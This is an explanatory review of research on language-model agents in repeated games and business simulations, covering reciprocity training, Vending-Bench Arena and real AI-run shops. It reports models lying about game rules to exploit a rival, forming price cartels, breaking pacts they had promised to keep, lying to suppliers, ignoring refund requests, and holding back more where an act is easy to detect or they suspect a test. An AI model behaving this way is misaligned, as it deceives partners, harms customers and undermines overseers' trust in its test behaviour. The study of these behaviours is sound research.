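Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained small language models on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt doesn't name the game and calls the moves A and B.
- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both players can see all the values. They say at the same time how many of each item they want. If they ask for more than there are, each gets a share in proportion to their request.
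- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins by the same rule. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Both send a message before making their claims, and afterwards they see each other's hands and claims.

In Trust-and-Split, the players do best together by telling the truth and letting whoever has the winning hand take all the coins. That player then gets 100 points and the other gets none, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, which are worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. An agent that always claims everything against a fair partner averages 52.5, and the partner averages 25.

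The game offers very little temptation to defect, with g and ℓ both only 0.11 in normalised terms. A greedy player with the losing hand gains 5 points, while the other player loses 50. Under grim trigger, the greedy player would then lose an average of 22.5 points in every later round, enough to deter the greedy claim at any δ above about 0.18.

### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Piche and colleagues first used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model plays a game several times from the same starting conditions and is then updated to make the moves from its better-than-average attempts more likely. Each model trained by playing against a copy of itself (self-play), and each copy's reward was its own points.

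Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up with the payoffs of greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started above the mutual-defection payoff and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better than greedy players for a while before falling to the greedy payoff, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

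Small neural networks drift towards defection in the same way, probably because neither copy retaliates reliably enough at first to make defection unprofitable. The result in Trust-and-Split suggests that even a small temptation to defect is enough to cause this drift.

### Exploiting a model that has stopped learning

Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights they kept frozen. At first the small model did badly at Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, and the gap between their scores kept growing.

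The small model sometimes exploited GPT-OSS-120B by lying about the rules. When it had scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. Its written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that the other player was lying.

The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, after roughly 150 steps, although Piche and colleagues ran that test only once. Both OpenAI models were set to use little reasoning, and they might have caught the lie if they had used more. Still, an opponent has plenty of time to find weaknesses in a model that stays fixed after release.

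### The Advantage Alignment update

To train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues developed for small networks. Like LOLA, Advantage Alignment accounts for the co-player's learning, but it needs far less computation.

The method relies on advantages. A move's advantage is how much better the rest of the game went for a player than it did on average. An ordinary update makes a move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A. Advantage Alignment replaces A with

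A + β × γ × B × H.

- **A** is the agent's own advantage from the current move, as in ordinary training.
- **B** is the co-player's advantage in the same round.
- **H** is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds. The last round counts γ times its value, the one before γ² times, and so on, so recent rounds matter most.
- **γ** is a discount factor, set at 0.9 or 0.96.
- **β** sets the strength of the extra term. At β = 0, the update is ordinary GRPO.

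The sign of B × H determines how the extra term changes the agent's behaviour.

| Agent's recent results | Effect of current move on co-player | Extra term | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Helps | Positive | Returning a favour |
| Good | Hurts | Negative | Not cheating a cooperator |
| Bad | Helps | Negative | Not rewarding a cheat |
| Bad | Hurts | Positive | Retaliating |

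Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and the co-player has just defected, giving the agent an advantage of −2. H is then 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. The agent retaliates, which gives the co-player an advantage of −2. The extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−2) × (−1.8) = 1.62. Even if retaliating had an advantage of −1 for the agent, the total would be +0.62, and training would make retaliation more likely. If the agent's advantage in the last round had been +2 instead, H would be +1.8 and the extra term −1.62. Even if defecting then had an advantage of +1 for the agent, the total would be −0.62, and training would make defection less likely.

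The formula comes from the assumption that the co-player more often chooses moves it expects to bring high rewards. If the agent treats the co-player well after the co-player makes moves that help the agent, the co-player will come to expect more from those moves and make them more often.

The agent needs to know the co-player's advantages only during training. The agents become greedy if β is too low, but if it is too high, they can increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

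### How well reciprocity worked

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected too.

Piche and colleagues compared three kinds of trained agent in Trust-and-Split. The defectors had learned from their own points, and the unconditional cooperators from the sum of both players' points. Each cell in the table shows the average payoff per round of the agent named on the left, over eight training runs.

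| Agent | Against a cooperator | Against an Advantage Alignment agent | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9 | 37.1 | 17.5 |
| Defector | 50.6 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 41.6 | 26.2 |

A defector that meets a cooperator earns 50.6, only 0.7 more than it would by cooperating, but the cooperator's payoff falls from 49.9 to 17.5. A fair player that claimed everything whenever it had the winning hand would get 25, so the trained cooperators must have given coins away even when they valued the coins more than the defector did. Against defectors, Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2 and the defectors earned 30.0, close to the 27.5 that defectors get against each other.

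Results in Split No-Comm were similar. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum, while two defectors got 82.5 each. Against constant defectors, Advantage Alignment agents earned 82.0 and the defectors earned 86.5. Unconditional cooperators earned only 68.3 against constant defectors, who earned 141.7. However, Advantage Alignment agents also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 134 while the cooperators earned 102.7.

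Piche and colleagues also froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them, as they had with GPT-OSS-120B. The new agents learned to cooperate and found no way to earn more.

Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced roughly the right behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games, where it is less clear what counts as a defection.

Without the extra term, every run turned greedy. In Split No-Comm, agents also turned greedy unless they practised against older versions of themselves. In Trust-and-Split, agents barely improved unless the training compared games with the same hands, so that lucky draws did not look like good play.

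**The method often failed.** Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, as did two of the eight in Split No-Comm. The averages above include these runs, so a typical successful agent was more cooperative than those averages indicate. If agents from the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split earned about 27.5 in self-play, those from the other six averaged about 46. A developer would need to test each trained agent before relying on it.

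The method also failed to transfer to another model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen. In all three runs, its output became malformed after about 400 steps. They didn't adjust the settings for Olmo, so the failure may come from the training setup rather than from reciprocity.

All the games lasted ten rounds, so an agent that worked out the length could have profited by defecting in the last one. Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained the agents on games of random length instead. This suggests the agents weren't counting rounds, though more capable agents might.

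### Learning from a record of past payoffs

A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights if its prompt includes a record of its past actions and the rewards it received. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a record can undo earlier training. They studied how an agent learns from its own rewarded deviations and how it copies those of other agents.

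**Learning from one's own results.** Han, Xiong and colleagues had trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use Python, one with GRPO and the other with DPO, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. When solving maths problems, the models could either run Python code, at a cost of 0.7, or reason without it, at a cost of 0.2. They solved easy problems for up to five rounds, with a growing record of their results, before attempting a hard problem. The table shows results on 157 hard problems.

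| Model | Tool use, no earlier rounds | Tool use, five rounds | Accuracy, no earlier rounds | Accuracy, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The versions trained to use the tool lost the most accuracy and ended up slightly worse than the original model.

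This looks more like a bad generalisation than the drift towards self-interest that Han, Xiong and colleagues describe. A habit of skipping the tool, which made sense on easy problems, seems to have carried over to hard ones, where it didn't. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, and using the tool reduced the payoff by 0.5. The tool was therefore worth using on an easy problem only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by 42 percentage points, but on a hard problem 10 points were enough. On the hard problems, the GRPO version gained about 0.2 per problem by using the tool less but lost about 0.7 through wrong answers.

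**Copying others.** In the other experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly decided whether to "collude", which in the example prompt meant investing in a shared pool. If enough agents invested, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the investors lost 20% and the others lost nothing. Earlier training had taught some of the models not to invest.

When success required four investors, the original model initially invested 76.8% of the time, the DPO version 57.1% and the GRPO version 35.7%. Each agent then saw the others' choices and the outcome. Over the three rounds, investment rose when success required two or four investors and fell, often to almost zero, when it required six or eight. Changing the size of the gains and losses had less effect than changing the number of investors required.

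One group of eight GRPO-trained agents needed four investors for its pool to succeed. Five agents invested in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Under the rules in the prompt, a successful pool paid everyone, so the last three gained nothing by joining. This is good evidence that agents imitate success, but weak evidence that they abandon their training for profit. Investing was also closer to cooperation than to defection, because it benefited the whole group at some risk to the investor.

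**Bargaining between groups** gave a more mixed result. In each of 87 scenarios, eight agents negotiated for six rounds in opposing roles, such as bar owners who wanted a higher noise limit and residents who wanted a lower one. Han, Xiong and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent's proposal failed to move the limit in the direction its role required.

Agents violated their roles most often when one side heavily outnumbered the other. Violations increased over time for the original Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini, and the GPT models often kept to their roles until about the third round. But a Qwen version trained with DPO to follow its role committed few violations throughout the six rounds. The effects of training can therefore withstand some pressure from experience, although Han, Xiong and colleagues conclude that training offers only limited protection.

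### When fine-tuning makes models too accommodating

Training a model to imitate cooperative play can make it easier to exploit. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, on tens of thousands of examples of strategies such as tit-for-tat and fair splitting. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using the reward

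payoff − λₑ × exploitability − λ꜀ × collusion − λₓ × harm to others.

Exploitability is how much more a set of aggressive opponents earns than the agent does. Collusion is how often the agent joins a willing partner in harmful coordination. Harm to others includes failed deals and inefficient auctions. The three λ values weight these penalties and differ from game to game.

Gemma showed the clearest over-cooperation, in a negotiation over books, hats and balls where each player's values for the items were private. Before any training, aggressive opponents earned only 0.06 points more than Gemma. After Gemma imitated the examples, they earned 6.03 points more than Gemma because it had learned to concede on every item. Reinforcement learning cut the gap to 0.14 points and raised Gemma's own payoff against ordinary opponents from 7.05 to 10.93.

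Arumugam and colleagues tested two models on five games. Imitation made the models easier to exploit in five of the ten cases, harder in four and no different in one, although the researchers write that it made them easier to exploit in every game. After reinforcement learning, the models were harder to exploit than the originals in five cases and easier in four.

In an eight-round prisoner's dilemma, aggressive opponents initially earned 5 points a round more than Qwen, the same gap as between Always Defect and Always Cooperate. Imitation reduced the gap to 3.125, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 1.25. For Gemma, the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures, and in both the final model was no harder to exploit than the original. In one set, the gap is 0.625 throughout. A tit-for-tat player has the same gap against Always Defect, because it falls 5 points behind in the first round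 and then defects for the other seven, so Gemma may have had little left to learn.

It is also unclear whether the penalties caused the improvements. GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, so a penalty shared by every attempt cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and write that they calculate exploitability separately for each attempt, but their printed algorithm subtracts the same penalty from all attempts, which would have no effect. They also report no comparison with reinforcement learning on payoffs alone. Practice against opponents such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger may have taught the models to reciprocate without the penalties.

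### Rewards based on moral principles

Researchers can also replace the game's payoffs with a reward that expresses a moral principle. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) did this with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points. The deontological reward, based on a rule about right action, penalised the model for defecting on a co-player that had just cooperated. The study also tested a selfish reward and a mixture of selfish and moral rewards.

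The utilitarian model learned to cooperate whatever its opponent did. The deontological model mostly defected after its opponent defected, although its reward did not require it to retaliate. Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training.

Tennant and colleagues found that some of the learned strategies carried over to four other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle.

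*Pedagogical Games* reports that models trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games. The game's complexity also had to suit the model's ability. The training that best protects an agent from exploitation may therefore differ from the training that makes it behave better in general.

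### A better team score with less help

Rewarding a team for its results doesn't guarantee that its members will help each other. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), two agents each choose among options whose values are visible, but one option is secretly unsafe. Each agent can either earn a reward for its own work or give up reward to find out which of the other's options is unsafe and post a warning. Before any optimisation, three of the five models tested stopped seeking this information close to the point where doing so no longer benefited them individually.

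Malenfant then used a program that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to raise its score, half of which depended on the team's success. One model, Muse Spark 1.1, went from a 22.2% success rate to 100%, but it looked up information for the other agent at 0.3% of opportunities, down from 51.1%. In the training scenarios, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The new instructions were to avoid that option and take the next best, so the agents no longer needed warnings.

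When Malenfant broke the link between value and safety, success with the new instructions fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% with the original instructions. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, success with the new instructions fell to zero, compared with 100% with the original ones. Optimisation had removed a cooperative habit because it was unnecessary at the time, and the habit did not return when it became necessary.

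To rule out shortcuts, Malenfant tested each set of instructions on scenarios that looked identical but had different unsafe options. Muse Spark then learned to look up the information and pass it on.

### Three remedies and the opponent's best response

To keep agents from drifting toward greed, a developer can reward cooperation itself, reward the group's total payoff, or teach reciprocity. Each method gives a self-interested opponent different incentives.

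An agent rewarded for cooperation itself learns to cooperate whatever its opponent does, so the opponent does best by always defecting. Gemma showed a similar weakness when it made concessions after imitating fair negotiators. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that moral constraints can encourage cooperation but leave models more open to exploitation.

**Rewarding the group's total** also gives an agent a reason to cooperate whatever its co-player does. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the co-player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the co-player defects. The agent has a stronger incentive to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator.

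A far-sighted agent could still decide to punish a defector for the group's sake. One round of punishment would lower the total by 3, and each later round of mutual cooperation would add 1 compared with being exploited, so punishment would have to secure more than three such rounds to be worthwhile. But if agents train only with others that have the same reward, they rarely meet a defector and have little chance to learn this. The summed-reward agents in Trust-and-Split trained this way, and defectors exploited them easily.

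**Teaching agents to reciprocate** makes cooperation the opponent's best response. In Trust-and-Split, an opponent facing Advantage Alignment agents earned 30.0 by being greedy, 37.1 by always cooperating and 41.6 by reciprocating. The deontological reward had a partly similar effect, because the model trained on it usually retaliated. Against a committed defector, reciprocity only limits an agent's loss.

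The remedies would also produce different behavior if the temptation to cheat suddenly grew. In the crate example, suppose that cheating once brings $50,000. An agent rewarded for cooperation would still ship good parts. An agent rewarded for the group's total would cheat a cooperating partner, because the two companies would make $50,000 between them instead of $6,000. A reciprocal agent could deter its partner from cheating only if the partner expected at least about a 96% chance each week that the trade would continue.

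Piche and colleagues tested their agents with the same payoffs they had used in training, so it isn't known whether a reciprocal agent would itself resist such an offer. In training, the agent learned to respond to a co-player's conduct but never faced a change in the payoffs.

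## Market simulations and deployed agents

In most of the experiments so far, the researcher decided what counted as cooperating. An agent that runs a business has to decide for itself whether to propose an agreement, what to include in it and whether to keep it.

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which language models face these choices over a year. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers on the internet, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance on the last day, and the prompt makes clear that nothing else counts.

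In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several models each run a machine at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money. Each model's score is still its own balance, so an agreement helps a model only if it makes that model richer.

### What a one-cent undercut earns

Suppose three shops buy canned drinks for $1.50 each and agree to charge at least $2.15. Thirty customers come each day and all go to the cheapest shop, or split evenly if prices are the same.

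| Situation | Cans sold by the shop | Profit per can | Profit for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | 10 | $0.65 | $6.50 |
| The shop charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | 30 | $0.64 | $19.20 |
| The shop charges $2.15, another $2.14 | 0 | none | $0 |
| All three sell at cost | 10 | $0 | $0 |

Undercutting by one cent nearly triples a day's profit. If the other shops respond by selling at cost from then on, keeping the agreement is worth 6.50/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 19.20, so the agreement holds only if δ is at least 1 − 6.50/19.20, or about 0.66. With four shops the minimum δ rises to about 0.75, because each shop has a smaller share of the market under the agreement and so gains more by undercutting.

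The sucker's loss ℓ is zero here because a shop that holds its price at $2.15 while its rivals sell at cost earns nothing, just as it would if it matched them. A shop therefore loses almost nothing by proposing a price floor, even to rivals who will probably ignore it.

Each round lasts only a day, and a shop can expect there to be another, so a δ of 0.66 is easy to reach. But if rivals take a week to react, a shop that cheats collects $19.20 seven times, and the daily δ has to be about 0.94. The year also has a known last day. If a shop were sure that its rivals would keep to the floor and take a week to notice an undercut, it should keep to the floor until the final week and cheat then. Cheating in the spring would bring the same week of high profits but lose the steady income from the months that followed.

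This is much simpler than the simulation. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), but sales also vary with the season, the weather and the day of the week. Each machine holds many products, so a shop can honor an agreement on one product while breaking it on another.

Costs also differ, which can matter more than patience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 talked its suppliers down to about half the price that its successor, Opus 4.8, accepted. If one of the three shops pays $1.00 a can while its rivals pay $1.50, it makes $11.50 a day under the agreement. In a price war it can charge $1.49, take every customer and make $14.70. No δ would make the agreement worth keeping for that shop, because it earns more in the price war meant to punish defection.

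### The July 2026 round

In July 2026 Andon Labs ran simulated vending games between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models used human pseudonyms, so none knew which model ran which vending machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices after learning that they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor of $2.15 but soon set its own price at $2.14.

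Across all games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 that a pact would last all year, silently broke it 12 days later and waited a week before admitting it. It also reports that in another game Opus 5 sent an email with a subject line about stopping the price war, while its records showed a plan to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products.

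The calculation above gives Opus 5 no reason to break that pact with Kimi K3 so early, unless the pact came near the end of the year. Opus 5 may have expected Kimi K3 to cheat first, had lower costs, or considered only the next few days' sales.

The 11 broken agreements are also a count rather than a rate, and a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. It often refused to collude at first, on ethical grounds, and later gave in. At one point it suggested dividing the market by product line, which it reasoned would avoid an anticompetitive agreement, but dividing a market is also a form of collusion. Opus 5 also tried to maintain its agreements. When it sold goods wholesale to its rivals, it offered bulk discounts on the condition that they kept to the agreed retail prices, which gave them a reason to cooperate besides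 the fear of a price war.

Opus 5 broke the most agreements in the Arena but did not win. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 last with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising another news report. Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it played alone, though TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents that balance as the result of competition.

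GPT-5.6 Sol won while treating customers better. It paid $655 in refunds over six games, roughly $110 a game or about 1.5% of its final balance, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 in total. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

A price agreement is cooperation only from the sellers' point of view. In the three-shop example, customers pay $19.50 a day more at the price floor than they would at cost, or about $7,100 a year. Some would also go without a drink they would have bought at $1.50. The two agents swapping crates of good parts created value for both companies, whereas most of a cartel's gain comes from people who had no say in the agreement. This is why price-fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States and many other countries.

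The collapse of such an agreement can therefore be welcome. The first undercut saves customers only a cent a can, and most of the benefit comes when the other shops retaliate by cutting their prices too. Competition authorities deliberately make defection more tempting by offering immunity or reduced fines to the first cartel member that confesses.

GPT-5.6 Sol similarly turned down Opus 5's conditional discounts and repeatedly reported them to the simulated management. According to TechRepublic, every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing happened. A rival that observed this could learn that being reported carried no risk.

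The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of whether an agent behaves well, because keeping an agreement with a cartel harms customers and breaking it may help them. But Opus 5 made promises that it planned to break, which is still a bad sign for its other partners. Doing the same in an honest trade, such as the exchange of parts, would hurt the partner and benefit nobody else.

### From one model to the next

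Anthropic's models have varied widely in how readily they form cartels. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), drawing on Andon Labs' post, reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got three rivals to agree to prices of $2.50 and $3.00.

Opus 4.8, released in May, fixed prices less often. When it joined an agreement, it raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and it frequently threatened a price war against any shop that charged less. In one threat, it told a competitor that the other two had "far deeper reserves". Such a threat works like grim trigger, except that the agent states it in advance. Opus 4.8 later wrote in its notes that the agreement had held perfectly.

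When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it reasoned mostly about the risk of punishment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. If those explanations are accurate, Opus 4.8 was responding to incentives, and its restraint should weaken wherever reports go unanswered.

Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in the five games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished last of the three. In one game it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

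Five games are too few to establish much, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent around six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to reach an agreement. The share of Fable 5's emails that concerned coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's, so Andon Labs concluded that email volume did not fully explain the gap.

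The trend reversed in September, after Opus 5's cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four games in which none of the three models colluded. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But its rivals were not organising cartels, so it may never have faced the repeated offers and threats that Opus 5's competitors faced.

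Whatever stopped Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol from fixing prices did not make them honest in general. Opus 5.5 was still willing to deceive its suppliers. In one game it was paying $1.35 for sodas but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false figure. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, although Andon Labs had cited earlier GPT models as an example of doing well without misconduct.

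The three sellers averaged about $8,900 in September without cartels and about $5,900 in July with them. Sellers can therefore do well in the Arena without colluding, but the comparison doesn't show that collusion lost money, because the models were different and some were better at business.

### Told to make money, and perhaps suspecting a test

All these models had instructions to maximise their bank balance. Pal and colleagues found that a similar instruction could end a model's cooperation, so some of the behaviour in the Arena may reflect obedience to the prompt more than a general inclination to cheat. But a company could easily give an agent the same instruction, and the agent might read it as permission to mislead suppliers.

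The models also often realise that they are in a simulation. This may make them behave worse than they would in a real shop, because they see no real victims, or better, because they suspect that examiners are watching. Fable 5 thought it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 reasoned in one case that the simulation allowed price coordination by message, but in another it avoided coordinating because this was "probably against the rules".

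Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when researchers at Andon Labs tried to get it to, but it lied to suppliers and fixed prices. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits may depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than on how much harm it would do. If so, a model's refusals in a test would be a poor guide to what it does when nobody is looking.

### A shopkeeper that customers could talk round

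Real shops have produced almost the opposite problem. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs. Its prompt also included an instruction to generate profits and a warning that Claude would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Staff persuaded the shopkeeper over Slack to hand out discount codes and to let other people lower their prices afterwards based on those codes. It also gave some items away free. When someone questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, it agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, and the shop lost money.

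Anthropic suggests that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant discounts. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the shopkeeper came close to playing Always Cooperate. Customers lost nothing by asking for a discount, and the shop would have lost little by refusing, but the shopkeeper treated each request as a chance to help. It did this despite being told to make a profit, so that instruction alone can't explain the ruthlessness of the models in the Arena. Those models were also newer, their instructions were more strongly worded, and they mostly wrote to other businesses instead of chatting with people in the same office.

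In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools for tracking costs and stock. Anthropic also made the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and the weeks of losses largely stopped. A second agent acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the shop gave more refunds and store credit instead. The chief executive had the same inclination to help as the shopkeeper and was a weak check on it. Fixed procedures seem to have helped more, probably because customers can't change them by persuasion.

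Andon Labs ran a similar shop in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where journalists were more interested in breaking it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Futurism says a second agent acted as chief executive there too.

These customers were testing the shops for fun, and the sums were small. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company's seven real machines had made about $14,000 in sales to more than 500 people by August 2025. The shops still give direct evidence that people look for an agent's cooperative habits and take advantage of them, as theory predicts for any strategy that doesn't respond to exploitation.

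### Pricing software at petrol stations

For years, firms have used simpler software to set prices, and its effects are visible in market data. The best-known evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017 and stations must report price changes to the authorities. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied this market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020).

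The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how large those changes were, and how fast it reacted to rivals. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used the adoption rate across each station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt.

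Adoption raised profit margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. This counts against the idea that the software just predicted demand better, since better predictions should have helped isolated stations too. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and stayed the same if only one did. The version published in 2024 found the same pattern in areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

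The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the pricing software. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the software gradually learned to avoid undercutting, as the simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues did. But a station that changed its price ten times a day would make only 3,650 changes in a year, far fewer than those sellers needed. If the petrol software learned to collude, it must have learned much faster or started from data the supplier already had. Station managers may also have adjusted its settings once they saw how their rivals' software reacted.

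Later studies of other markets found that software can raise prices without learning to punish rivals. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay studied online shops selling allergy medicines. Some could change prices every hour and others only once a week. A slow shop gains little by cutting its price if a fast rival will match it within the hour, so prices can stay above the competitive level without any agreement. Musolff (2022) found that some sellers on Amazon had set their software to follow a human-designed strategy of raising prices at regular intervals, which led rivals' software to raise theirs.

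A shared supplier can have a similar effect. Calder-Wang and Kim (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied software that recommends rents to American landlords. Landlords who used it raised rents more in good times and lowered them more in bad times, which suggests that it helped them respond to demand. But rents were also higher in areas where more buildings used the software, including in buildings that didn't use it. If many landlords take advice from one company, their prices can move together without the landlords having to trust each other.

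These mechanisms would respond differently to a new incentive to undercut. A seller that keeps its price high because a fast rival will match any cut has a reason to undercut as soon as the rival slows down. Software with a fixed rule would go on raising its price until someone rewrote the rule, no matter how much a lower price would earn. High margins don't distinguish the two cases, and none of these studies observed what the software did after undercutting had become more profitable.
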